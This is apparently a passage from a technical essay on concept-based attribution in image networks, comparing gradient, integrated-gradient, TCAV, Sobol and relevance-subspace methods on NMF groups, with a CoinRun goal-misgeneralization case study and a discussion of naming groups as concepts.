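If a single ReLU outputs max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 3) and both groups equal 2, the output is 1 and its gradient with respect to each group is 1. Gradient times activation therefore gives each group 2, for a total of 4, which is four times the output. Removing either group leaves 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.

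The output min(g₁ + g₂, 1) stops rising once it reaches 1. Its value is again 1, but the gradient is 0, so both groups get an attribution of 0. Removing either group alone also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1, so the output falls only when both are removed.

Both problems were known before the 2018 article. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a ReLU with a constant of −10. When its input is just below 10, gradient times input gives the input no credit. Just above 10, the input's credit jumps to slightly more than 10 and the constant gets −10. The two nearly cancel, because the output has barely changed. The paper also describes an output that saturates, such as min(g₁ + g₂, 1), and points out that removing one input at a time misses the inputs' contributions there,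 as gradient times input does.

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and divides the whole change in the output among the inputs. With a reference of zero, it gives each group 0.5 on both toy outputs. The DeepLIFT paper notes that gradient times input also implicitly uses a reference, an input of all zeros.

### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it for a network's inputs in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and the same derivation works for a hidden layer.

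Let F(A) be the logit that the later layers compute from the activations A. Multiply all the activations by a number α and let α rise from 0 to 1, so that the layer goes from silence to its actual state. When α rises by a tiny amount dα, each activation rises by A(p, c) dα. The logit then changes by the sum of A(p, c) × G_α(p, c) dα, where G_α is the gradient at αA. Adding up these steps gives

F(A) − F(0) = Σ A(p, c) × Ḡ(p, c), where Ḡ(p, c) = ∫₀¹ G_α(p, c) dα

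Ḡ is the average gradient along the path. A group's attribution has the same formula as before, with Ḡ in place of G:

integrated attribution of g = Σ S(p, g) × C(g, c) × Ḡ(p, c)

The contributions of the groups and the residual now add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the logit for this image and the logit when all the layer's activations are zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 points, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues use 30.

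For the output max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 3), each group has strength 2α along the path. The sum passes 3 at α = 0.75, so the gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the last quarter. The average gradient is 0.25, and each group gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. For min(g₁ + g₂, 1), the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, so each group again gets 0.5.

| Output | Value | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Removing one group |
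|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 3) | 1 | 2 each | 0.5 each | 1 each |
| min(g₁ + g₂, 1) | 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0 each |

Of the methods in the table, only integrated gradients gives effects that add up to the output. It is also the only one that gives the same effects whether the output requires both groups or either one is enough. Removal distinguishes these cases, but its effects add up to 2 when both groups are required and 0 when either is enough. The choice depends on whether the reader wants to divide the logit among the groups or know what would happen without one of them.

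The starting point must also be chosen. A layer of zeros is convenient, but a black photograph wouldn't necessarily produce it, because the constants in earlier layers can still activate some channels. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) describes an alternative in which the input moves gradually from one image to another, and the hidden activations change along a path that is usually curved. The attribution multiplies the gradient at each point on the path by the change in the activation there, and the total is the difference between the logits of two real inputs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues instead scale the groups' weights and feed the reconstruction SC to the later layers, which leaves out the residual.

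The shape of the path also matters. Suppose the output is max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 3), and g₁ rises from 0 to 2 before g₂ does. The output stays at 0 while g₁ rises and then increases to 1 as g₂ rises, so g₂ gets all the credit. If g₂ rises first, all the credit goes to g₁ instead. The straight path splits the credit equally, and so do Shapley values, a method from economics that averages each input's contribution over all orders of adding the inputs.

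Even integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For the output min(g₁, g₂) with strengths of 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits g₁ with the entire value of 1, because g₁ is smaller along the whole path. Shapley values give each group half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

They nonetheless used axioms to argue for the straight path. The axioms include completeness and the requirement that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions, which DeepLIFT can violate. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to some of their uniqueness claims, and supplies four other sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such a theorem is useful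 to someone who already wants the axioms, but it can't show that the resulting numbers are the right ones for a particular question about a group.

### Sensitivity to a direction

Another family of methods asks how the logit responds to a small step in a group's direction, regardless of how much of the group the image contains. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced this measure for concepts that a user defines with examples. To study stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for the two sets. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, v, represents stripes. The sensitivity of the zebra logit is the directional derivative

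lim (ε → 0) [F(A + εv) − F(A)] ÷ ε = G · v

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), computes this for every photograph of a zebra and reports the fraction with a positive result. If 80 photographs out of 100 have one, the score is 0.8. A barely positive derivative counts as much as a large one. Because even random photographs produce some direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random examples and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

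A channel factor from NMF can serve as the direction instead. A group's attribution is then the sum, over all positions, of the derivative in the direction of its channel factor multiplied by the group's strength at that position. In the matrix with three positions, the derivative is 1.4 for group a and −0.7 for group b. These derivatives would be the same if the photograph contained no trace of a or b, but the attributions would be zero.

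*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses directional derivatives in this way. Its method, ICE, applies NMF to many images of one class together and averages each group's derivative over all positions and images. This gives each group a single weight for the whole class, which hides how the derivative varies from image to image in most layers.

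A derivative is also unreliable if its direction is wrong. In tests on synthetic images of birds, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) examined a network that was insensitive to a concept, so the TCAV score should have been 0.5. Directions from the usual type of classifier could produce arbitrary scores. NMF doesn't use a classifier, but a shift in the direction can distort the derivative in a similar way. For example, the derivative is −0.7 for b but 0 for the mixed group (2, 1, 4, 3).

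### Layers where the estimate is exact

In many image networks, only an average over all positions and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. Zhang and colleagues recommend factorizing there, because the logit is then a weighted sum of the activations and the gradient never changes. If w holds the linear layer's 'weights' for the class, one per channel, the logit is

logit = Σ (mean strength of g) × (C(g) · w) + (mean residual) · w + constant

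Here the sum runs over the groups, and C(g) is the channel factor of group g. Each group's term is its exact contribution. The matrix with three positions fits this formula if w = (1.5, 0.9, −1.2, 0.3), because averaging over three positions divides every weight by 3 and gives the gradient used above. Group a has a mean strength of 4/3 and C(a) · w = 4.2, so its contribution is again 5.6. Removing the group lowers the logit by 5.6, and integrated gradients from zero also gives 5.6.

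But the contributions of the mixed groups, 2.8 and 0, are just as exact. A linear layer removes the error in estimating the effect of a given share of the activations, but it doesn't affect how NMF divides the activations into shares.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues turned this into a general result about the penultimate layer, just before the final linear layer. They adapted several attribution methods from pixels to groups and worked out what each computes there. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion (removing one group at a time) all rank the groups by their contributions to the logit. RISE, which averages the output over random maskings that keep the group, gives the same ranking, but its values are shifted and scaled. They proved that these four methods are optimal on three measures of faithfulness, which compare the groups' attributions with the change in the output when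 groups are removed or added.

Methods that use only the gradient do worse because they give a group the same value whether it fills the image or is missing from it. One of these methods, VarGrad, uses the variance of the gradient under small random changes. The gradient of a linear layer is constant, so VarGrad returns 0 for every group.

The optimality theorems apply only to the reconstruction from the groups, so all four methods would still count as optimal even if the residual were important. The theorems also don't cover mixed4d, the layer the notebook uses, because they require a layer that feeds directly into the averaging, which in GoogLeNet is mixed5b. The evidence for earlier layers is only experimental. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that importance estimates generally became more faithful towards the end of the network.

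The last layer gives the most reliable attributions, but its groups may be the least informative. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) argue in *CRAFT* that a classifier pulls images of the same class together in its final layers, so concepts that were separate earlier may blend into one.

### Varying all the groups at once

*CRAFT* measures how much the output fluctuates when the groups' strengths vary at random. It avoids gradients because, it argues, they are noisy in large networks, and directional derivatives get noisier the further a layer is from the output.

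The method multiplies each group's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, its mask, rebuilds the activations from the weakened groups, and runs the later layers on the result. Let Mᵢ be the mask of group i and Y the output. The total Sobol index of the group is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the output when only Mᵢ varies and the other masks stay fixed, averaged over many settings of those masks. Dividing it by the overall variance of the output gives a number between 0 and 1. An unused group gets 0 because changing its mask doesn't affect the output.

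The total Sobol index includes a group's interactions with other groups, which a single removal can miss. For the saturating output min(g₁ + g₂, 1), removing one group has no effect, but each group has a total index of about 0.76 because the output depends on it when the other group's mask is low. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

Each group also gets 0.76 on max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 3), so the index can't distinguish the two toy outputs any better than integrated gradients can. More seriously, the index discards the sign of a contribution. If the later layers are linear, the index is proportional to the square of the contribution, so contributions of 5.6 and −2.8 become 0.8 and 0.2, which don't show that the second group counts against the class. The Sobol index can therefore rank a strongly opposing group above a weakly supporting one, which is why it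 isn't among the four optimal methods for the penultimate layer.

*CRAFT* reports that its index ranked groups more faithfully than TCAV scores did. The test, on more than 100,000 images, measured how quickly the logit fell as groups were removed in order of importance and how quickly it rose as they were added. The result is good evidence against scores that keep only the sign of a derivative, as TCAV's do, but weaker evidence against gradient times activation, which keeps both the sign and the size.

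### Is attribution trustworthy at all?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges recent work suggesting that many attribution techniques are unreliable. It also considers whether the whole idea of attribution might be flawed, because an output can result from interactions that can't be captured by dividing credit among separate inputs. The function max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 3) is a simple example, since its credit goes entirely to one group or the other depending on the path.

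Olah and colleagues argue that path-dependence is less severe for high layers. The relationship between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so the path hardly matters. For layers further apart, attribution from high-level features to the output is, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they believe path-dependence isn't the main concern there. They also treat the attribution method as replaceable and expect better methods to improve their interfaces automatically.

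No measurements accompany the claim about consistency. The later results from ResNet-50 support it, as does the argument about noise in *CRAFT*, which implies fewer problems close to the output. Mixed4d is an intermediate case because far fewer layers come after it than after the pixels, but still enough for the toy examples to apply.

Most of the evidence against attribution concerns attribution to pixels. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the saliency maps changed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the most discussed result of this test was that guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed. Both methods alter how the gradient passes through ReLUs. The review adds that passing is necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check, because other researchers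 have found important shortcomings in it.

If someone applied the same test to groups and randomized only the layers after mixed4d, the factorization would be exactly the same, because it uses nothing from those layers. Only the attributions would change. The heat maps and feature visualizations would look as convincing as before, so a reader who judged the display by its pictures could not notice the difference.

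Other evidence against attribution methods is harder to dismiss. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark that deleted the pixels with the highest attributions and retrained the network, in which several methods did little better than a random ranking. It also cites evidence that changes too small to see can alter an image's saliency map. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes an attack in which researchers fine-tuned a model to make its saliency maps unreliable. Groups might be more robust because each one adds up thousands of units, but these results don't guarantee it.

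The most general criticism comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods that are complete and that treat separate terms of a function separately, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. They prove that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, a user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when inferring from the attributions how the output would respond to a change in one feature near the actual input. This is because infinitely many pairs of models have the same attributions but respond differently.

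In the toy output min(g₁ + g₂, 1), each group has an integrated attribution of 0.5, yet making either one stronger doesn't raise the output. The reverse can also happen. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a group's strength goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the strength goes from 1 to 2. At a strength of 2, the integrated attribution is 0 because the output is the same as at the start, but the output is falling steeply there.

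The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, so complete and linear methods could be more reliable on a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, where these methods again proved unreliable for such questions. The gradient is cruder but does better, because it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. The sign of a group's attribution in the notebook likewise gives the direction of that effect. Group 1's attribution of 3.75 is positive, so slightly more of the group would raise the Labrador logit, but the value doesn't establish that the logit would fall by 3.75 without the group.

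They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. This is impractical for 103,488 units, but six groups have only 64 combinations of present and absent, and each takes one pass through the later layers. However, Sundararajan and colleagues noted that when pixels are altered, a score may drop simply because the altered input is unlike anything the network was trained on. Direct evaluation has a similar difficulty, since activations with one group removed may be just as unlike what the later layers normally receive.

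## Choosing what to factorize: activations, gradients or attributions

The notebook uses gradients only after NMF has formed the groups, but a user can also use them earlier, to form the groups. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* forms its own groups from activations, but describes three matrices to choose from, depending on the purpose. Groups from the activations, A, show what the network detected. Groups from the gradients, G, show what would change the output. Groups from the attributions, which are the entry-by-entry product of A and G, show what produced the current output.

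### One layer, three sets of groups

Suppose that each of four channels matters at only one position, a different one for each channel, and that every other entry of A and G is zero. The output is the Labrador logit, and the numbers are invented:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Whisker | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Stripe | 0 | −3 | 0 |

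A single group can reproduce only one entry of a column, because no two channels share a position. Leaving out an entry x adds x² to the squared error, so the best single group reproduces the entry with the largest absolute value. That entry is grass for the activations, stripe for the gradients and whisker for the attributions.

The whisker channel changed the logit more than any other channel, but factorizing the activations gives it a group only at k = 3, after the grass and ear channels. The grass channel's attributions are all zero, so factorizing the attributions never gives it a group.

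This makes attributions look like the obvious choice for explaining a prediction, but they have costs. The gradients differ from class to class, so each class needs its own groups. The table for the dog and the cat could compare two logits group by group only because both columns used the same six groups. (Factorizing the attributions to the difference between two logits would be another way to compare them.)

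Attribution errors also do more damage before factorization than after it. For example, when the output min(g₁ + g₂, 1) is saturated, gradient times activation wrongly gives both groups zero. If these zeros go into the factorization, it can't find the groups, whereas if NMF has already found them, a reader sees two pictures with a zero beside each and may wonder why.

Attribution can also miss the effect of a feature's absence. The stripe channel is inactive in this photograph, which supports the Labrador class because stripes would lower its logit, but the channel's attribution is zero because its activation is zero. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of attributions computed only on images of the class being explained. It proposes also computing attributions for the Labrador logit on photographs of other things, where stripes are present and get a negative attribution.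 Such a negative value can also be noise, so it does not prove that the network relies on the absence of stripes.

The 2018 article adds that a user can balance the three goals. It gives no formula, but notes that standard software minimizes the squared error of any matrix it receives, so a user can optimize for other objectives by changing the matrix first.

### A network that plays CoinRun

The most detailed trial of attribution-based groups, in 2020, used a video game instead of photographs. Two members of the team had also worked on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. In the game, CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The network receives one frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory of earlier frames, so two small squares in the corner encode the player's speed as shades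 of grey.

The network is much smaller than GoogLeNet, with five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and ten outputs. Nine outputs set the probabilities of the nine actions, and the tenth is the value function, which estimates future reward. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, and a later bonus counts for slightly less, so the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level. After about 2 billion time steps of training, the agent failed one level in 200.

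The team explained the value function, so a positive attribution means that an activation raised the network's estimate of how well the level would go, and a negative one means that it lowered the estimate. They used layer 2b, the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because the other layers were much harder to interpret. They computed attributions for a few thousand game frames by integrated gradients, starting from a layer of zeros, and made each position in each frame a row of one large matrix. The resulting groups apply to every frame, whereas the notebook's groups apply to only one photograph.

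Optimized images of the groups were featureless clouds of colour, so the team illustrated each group with patches from the frames that activated it most.

### Making signed attributions non-negative

Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so the team split the attribution matrix R into two non-negative matrices, P with the positive entries and N with the sizes of the negative ones, so that R = P − N. They placed N below P as extra rows. They mention that N could also go beside P as extra columns, which produces different kinds of groups.

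With extra rows, each group has one channel factor but two spatial factors, S⁺ for good news and S⁻ for bad news:

R ≈ (S⁺ − S⁻)C

With extra columns, each group has one spatial factor and two channel factors:

R ≈ S(C⁺ − C⁻)

This second form is the same as in semi-NMF, where a group can raise some channels and lower others.

Suppose a buzzsaw channel contributes −3 at one position and +1 at another. With extra rows, one group reproduces both numbers because its sign can vary between positions. Extra columns require two groups, since each group's sign for the channel is fixed.

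Suppose a coin channel contributes +3 at one position and +6 at another, and a wall channel contributes −1 and −2 at the same positions. One group is enough with extra columns, but extra rows require a separate group for each channel, because the coin channel appears only in the positive rows and the wall channel only in the negative ones.

Extra rows suit a reader who wants to know first what an object is and then whether it had a positive or negative effect in a particular place. But they may split channels into different groups when those channels counteract each other as parts of one mechanism.

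### Selection more than grouping

With k = 4, factorizing the attributions produced groups for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. All four plausibly affect whether the player reaches the coin. When the team factorized the activations into 16 groups, the first four responded to a short wall, the speed squares or the edge of the screen, a long wall, and the left end of a platform. The team concluded that attributions usually give more salient groups when k is small, because an attribution also reflects whether a response matters.

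That conclusion agrees with the grass example, but the comparison is rough because the first four of 16 groups are not the four that NMF would find at k = 4, and the team judged salience by eye.

More surprisingly, both kinds of factorization gave channel factors close to one-hot, with nearly all of a group's weight on a single channel. NMF mostly selected channels instead of combining them. Ranking the 32 channels by the total size of their attributions might have produced much the same list.

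When factors are one-hot, each group has a channel to itself. This satisfies one of the two conditions in Donoho and Stodden's uniqueness theorem, so the groups are less likely to be arbitrary mixtures. But one-hot factors in CoinRun provide little evidence about whether attribution-based NMF can merge many related channels, such as GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors. Merging such channels was the original reason for using a factorization.

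The attributions were also concentrated in very few places. In one frame, which the team had picked as an illustration, the ten combinations of position and group with the largest attributions accounted for over 80% of the total absolute attribution. The team suspects that the network recognizes objects by small configurations of pixels. Ten dots are hard to see on a frame, so the full display spreads each attribution over nearby positions. This makes its size easier to judge but its location less exact.

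### Signs that make no sense

Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, as expected. But in that frame, the buzzsaw group had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it, even though a buzzsaw should never have a positive attribution.

The team's best guess was collinearity, a problem familiar from statistics. When two things always occur together, the data don't determine how to divide an effect between them. Suppose that the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, and that the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could learn either of these rules, or many others:

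| | Coin | Wall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | +1% | +1% | +2% |
| Second rule | +3% | −1% | +2% |

Both rules perform equally well in training. Under the second, an accurate attribution is negative for the wall, even though a wall at the end of the level is as good a sign as the coin. The negative value correctly describes the network's arithmetic, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a judgement about walls. Finding out which rule a network has learned would require showing it a coin without a wall or a wall without a coin.

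Unusual frames were harder still. In one, the network wrongly detected a buzzsaw where the agent crouched against a mottled background, which lowered the value from 94% to 85% for a single time step. Most groups had both large positive and large negative attributions on that frame. On unusual frames, a significant part of the attribution was often in the residual, which the team displayed as an extra group.

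They suggest this might be because NMF gave every frame equal weight, so a few odd frames hardly influenced the groups. This is a drawback of sharing groups across thousands of frames, since the odd frames are often the ones that need explaining. Factorizing a single frame would fit that frame better, but the resulting groups might not match those of any other frame.

### Agents that ignore the coin

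In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent from the 2020 experiment did the same.

This fit poorly with the 2020 display, which had shown a group for coins with a positive effect on the value. When the researchers ran the same tools on the altered levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. Instead of a single coin group, there were now several groups that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers called the results somewhat inconclusive.

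The lead researcher of the 2020 work objected that the comparison used frames from the altered levels both to choose the groups and to measure their attributions. With attribution-based NMF, a channel that matters less is also less likely to get a group. The coin channel might therefore still have had a positive attribution that was too weak for it to get a group. Choosing the groups on the original levels and measuring them on the altered ones would have settled this.

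He also noted that attribution might fall because the earlier layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or because the later layers make less use of that response. Attribution multiplies the two effects, so telling them apart requires examining the activations and gradients separately. The altered levels also came from a newer version of the game without the speed squares, so the coin's location wasn't the only change.

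For the published paper, Langosco and colleagues tested the value function directly by comparing its output with and without a visible coin, on 950 images from different stages of the game. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In terms of the 2% example, the network had learned another rule, in which the value depended entirely on the end of the level and not on the coin.

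They also computed plain gradients for the pixels, without any groups. The signs were again hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value, so they used only the sizes. Based on these, the end wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but it was unclear whether the coin also mattered. The direct comparison was much simpler and gave a clearer answer, but someone had to suspect the coin first.

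In another test, they made the end wall permeable. The value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The value function helps to train the actions but doesn't choose them during play. Groups selected for their effect on the value may therefore be the wrong ones for explaining what the agent does, and the nine action outputs would be a better target.

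### Directions the output responds to

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) keeps activations and gradients as two separate vectors instead of multiplying them before the factorization. At each position, the vector *a* contains the layer's activations, and the context vector *c* contains how strongly the output responds to each of them. For gradient times activation, *c* is the gradient, and for integrated gradients from zero, it is the average gradient along the path.

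The relevance of a direction u, which has length 1 and combines channels, is

relevance of u = (u · a) × (u · c)

It is high when the activations contain a lot of u and the output responds positively to u. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for d directions at right angles to each other, the columns of a matrix U, that together have the highest average relevance over many positions and images:

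maximize E[(Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)], subject to UᵀU = I

The solution is the d eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues. A standard routine finds them without an initial guess, so local minima aren't a problem. Replacing c with a gives PCA without subtracting the mean.

In the four-channel example, PCA's first direction is grass, while PRCA's is the ear. The whisker has the largest effect, but PRCA ranks it last because its relevance is negative. PRCA therefore finds evidence for a class and leaves evidence against it in the remainder.

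However, an irrelevant channel doesn't always disappear. Suppose that grass and ear are active at the same position, with a = (10, 3) and c = (0, 0.5). The total relevance is 10×0 + 3×0.5 = 1.5, all of it from the ear. But PRCA's first direction is about (0.60, 0.80), which includes a lot of grass. Its relevance is 3.36, more than twice the total, and the other direction's is −1.86, which brings the sum back to 1.5. Averaging over many images, where grass and ears vary independently, may reduce this mixing.

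To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues traced the relevance of its first direction back to the pixels. They removed patches of the image in order of relevance, filled the holes from the surroundings and recorded how fast the class score fell. A lower test score means the class score fell faster. On VGG16 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for the first PCA direction, 7.67 for the most relevant single channel and 9.28 for a random direction.

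Using all the directions scored 5.97, so one direction scored better than the complete layer in this test. According to the paper, this is because the layer also carries inhibitory signals, which hide mildly relevant features in the full heat map. This is plausible, but the grass and ear example shows that directions can split into strongly positive and negative ones even when no channel counts against the class.

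### Splitting the relevance into several concepts

PRCA finds what matters as a whole, while its companion, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides it into parts by splitting the space of all channels into K orthogonal subspaces. For each subspace, DRSA takes the relevance at every data point, sets negative values to zero, and combines the results with two kinds of average.

Across data points, DRSA uses the root mean square, which favours relevance concentrated in a few data points. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. This rewards subspaces that specialize in something very relevant on some images. Across subspaces, DRSA squares the mean of the square roots, which favours balance. Here 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2, which discourages concentrating all the relevance in one subspace.

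For the "basketball" logit of VGG16, four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Because the subspaces together make up the whole space, their relevances add up exactly to that of the layer. But each subspace had a quarter of the layer's dimensions in the tests, so it isn't a single combination of channels that one optimized image could show. The search also starts from a random arrangement and can end at different solutions.

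The paper includes the comparison that was missing for CoinRun. Chormai and colleagues ran the same algorithm with the activations in place of the context vector, so that only the choice of what to analyse changed. They scored both versions with the patch test, now removing patches for all four parts in parallel. Lower is again better:

| Network and attribution method | From activations | From relevance | Largest error bar |
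|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 3.20 | 2.81 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), LRP | 2.80 | 2.53 | 0.16 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.08 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 2.76 | 2.52 | 0.25 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 2.64 | 2.45 | 0.21 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 2.40 | 2.16 | 0.40 |

Relevance was better in five settings and tied in the sixth, on the newest network. The gains are modest, and three of the five are smaller than the largest error bar. The test counts parts as distinct when they highlight different places, so it would miss two concepts that overlap, such as a zebra's shape and stripes.

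VGG16 partly recognizes cartons by watermarks in Chinese characters, which are common in its training photographs of cartons. One of the four subspaces for "carton" captured the watermark, although nobody had labelled it. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark subspace's excess relevance from the carton logit recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but that requires knowing about the watermark in advance.

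### Weighting the activations by relevance

A simpler approach is to keep NMF and change its input, as the 2018 article suggested. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, collect up to 60 images that a network assigns to one class and compute each position's average attribution to that class. They multiply the position's activations by this average, or by zero if the average is negative. The matrix stays non-negative, so they can factorize it with ordinary NMF, and they use six groups.

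This removes a patch of grass that doesn't affect the class. But all channels at a position get the same weight, so a grass channel that is active at the same position as an ear remains. It also removes positions that count against the class.

To check the groups, Herdt and Otero Baguer found the image crop closest to each group, joined the six crops into one picture and gave it to the network. When the groups came from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, the network predicted the intended class for 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The rate was still 71.0% when they took crops only from images that the network had assigned to other classes. For an earlier layer, the two rates were 56.3% and 30.0%. All four rates come from weighted activations, so they don't show how much the weighting helped.

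The picture for "Alaskan malamute" was one of the failures. The network gave it a probability of 0.14 for malamute and 0.37 for Eskimo dog, which suggests that the groups described sled dogs in general. The pair then replaced the attributions with scores from a linear classifier that separates malamute activations from Siberian husky activations. With the new groups, the probability of malamute rose to 0.50. The choice of what to factorize thus depends on both the class and the alternative the reader wants to compare it with.

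Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that training them on activations alone biases them against features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. Their version also uses gradients to choose the few directions that describe each input. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved the network's performance better. With a similar aim, *FACE* adds a term for the classifier's predictions to NMF's squared error.

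Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, supply a formula for the balance that the 2018 article left open. They extend PRCA to find directions U that maximize

E[(Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)] + (1/β) × E[‖Uᵀa‖²] + β × E[‖Uᵀc‖²]

Here a is the activation vector after subtracting its average. The first term is the relevance, the second measures the activations, and the third measures the response of the output. When β is close to zero, the second term dominates and the method becomes PCA of the activations. When β is very large, the third term dominates and the directions describe the gradients. For intermediate values, all three terms matter. The paper sets β so that activations and responses have equal total variance after rescaling, which worked well in all its tests. Since the activation term is still present,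 a strongly varying channel with no effect on the output can still contribute to the directions.

The goal is to train a small network to imitate a large one on a few classes. The small networks became more accurate than those trained with competing methods that also match intermediate layers, which is good evidence that the directions contain the information needed for the task. It doesn't show that a person could recognize any of the directions, and they lack the ban on negative numbers that makes NMF's groups tend to look like parts.

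## When a group can be read as a concept

NMF returns a group as numbers, and a person has to decide whether they represent a concept such as "floppy ear". People usually base that decision on the channels with the largest weights, the heat map, a feature visualization of the combined direction, and the image patches where the group is strongest, each of which can mislead.

### From weights to a name

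The channel factor shows which detectors a group combines, and a reader can look up a picture for each one. But the largest weights may describe only a small part of the group. Suppose one channel has a weight of 3 and a hundred others have weights of 0.5. The squared weights sum to 9 + 25 = 34, so the top channel accounts for only about a quarter of the total. Most readers would still name the group after it. A channel that is strongly active on almost every image can also get a large weight without being distinctive of the group.

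A heat map shows where a group is, but several things are usually present in the same place. A map that peaks over a dog's head fits "ear", "brown fur" and "dark eye on a light face" about equally well. Collins and colleagues found that their heat maps were coarse blobs that didn't quite line up with the objects. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a group by rescaling its heat map to run from 0 to 1 and highlighting the regions above 0.5. This can also mislead if each photograph's map is rescaled separately, because every photograph then gets a highlighted region, even if the group is barely present in it.

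The notebook makes each group's feature visualization by optimizing an image to maximize the sum of the activations, weighted by the channel factor. The image may show only part of the group. For group a = (2, 1, 0, 1), whose channels respond to ears, snouts, whiskers and fur, activations of (4, 2, 0, 2) match the group's proportions and score 12. Activations of (10, 0, 0, 0) score 20, so the optimization could produce a picture of ears alone. The notebook also draws only one image per group, which can hide a second meaning.

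Image patches show real objects, but if a group has several meanings, the patches that activate it most strongly may all show the same one. In the 2020 CoinRun experiment, one group responded strongly to coins. When the team looked for the strongest frame at each screen position separately, they found that it also responded to one of the speed squares in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed. Of the 16 labels the team wrote for groups of activations, four contained an "or", such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

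A reader may understand a group but have no word for it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which is familiar but has no short name. A network might also learn abstractions that are alien to people. The article therefore argues for pictures over words as labels.

### Three claims in one name

Calling a group "dog's head" implies that its channels fire together, that a person sees one thing in what they respond to, and that the network treats them as one thing. NMF provides evidence only that the channels fire together. The other two claims can be true or false independently, as three cases show:

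| Group | Do the channels fire together? | Does a person see one thing? | Does the network treat them as one thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and snouts that always appear together | Yes | Yes, a dog's head | Unknown |
| A car group that shares a channel with a cat group | Yes | Probably, a car | Depends on the later layers |
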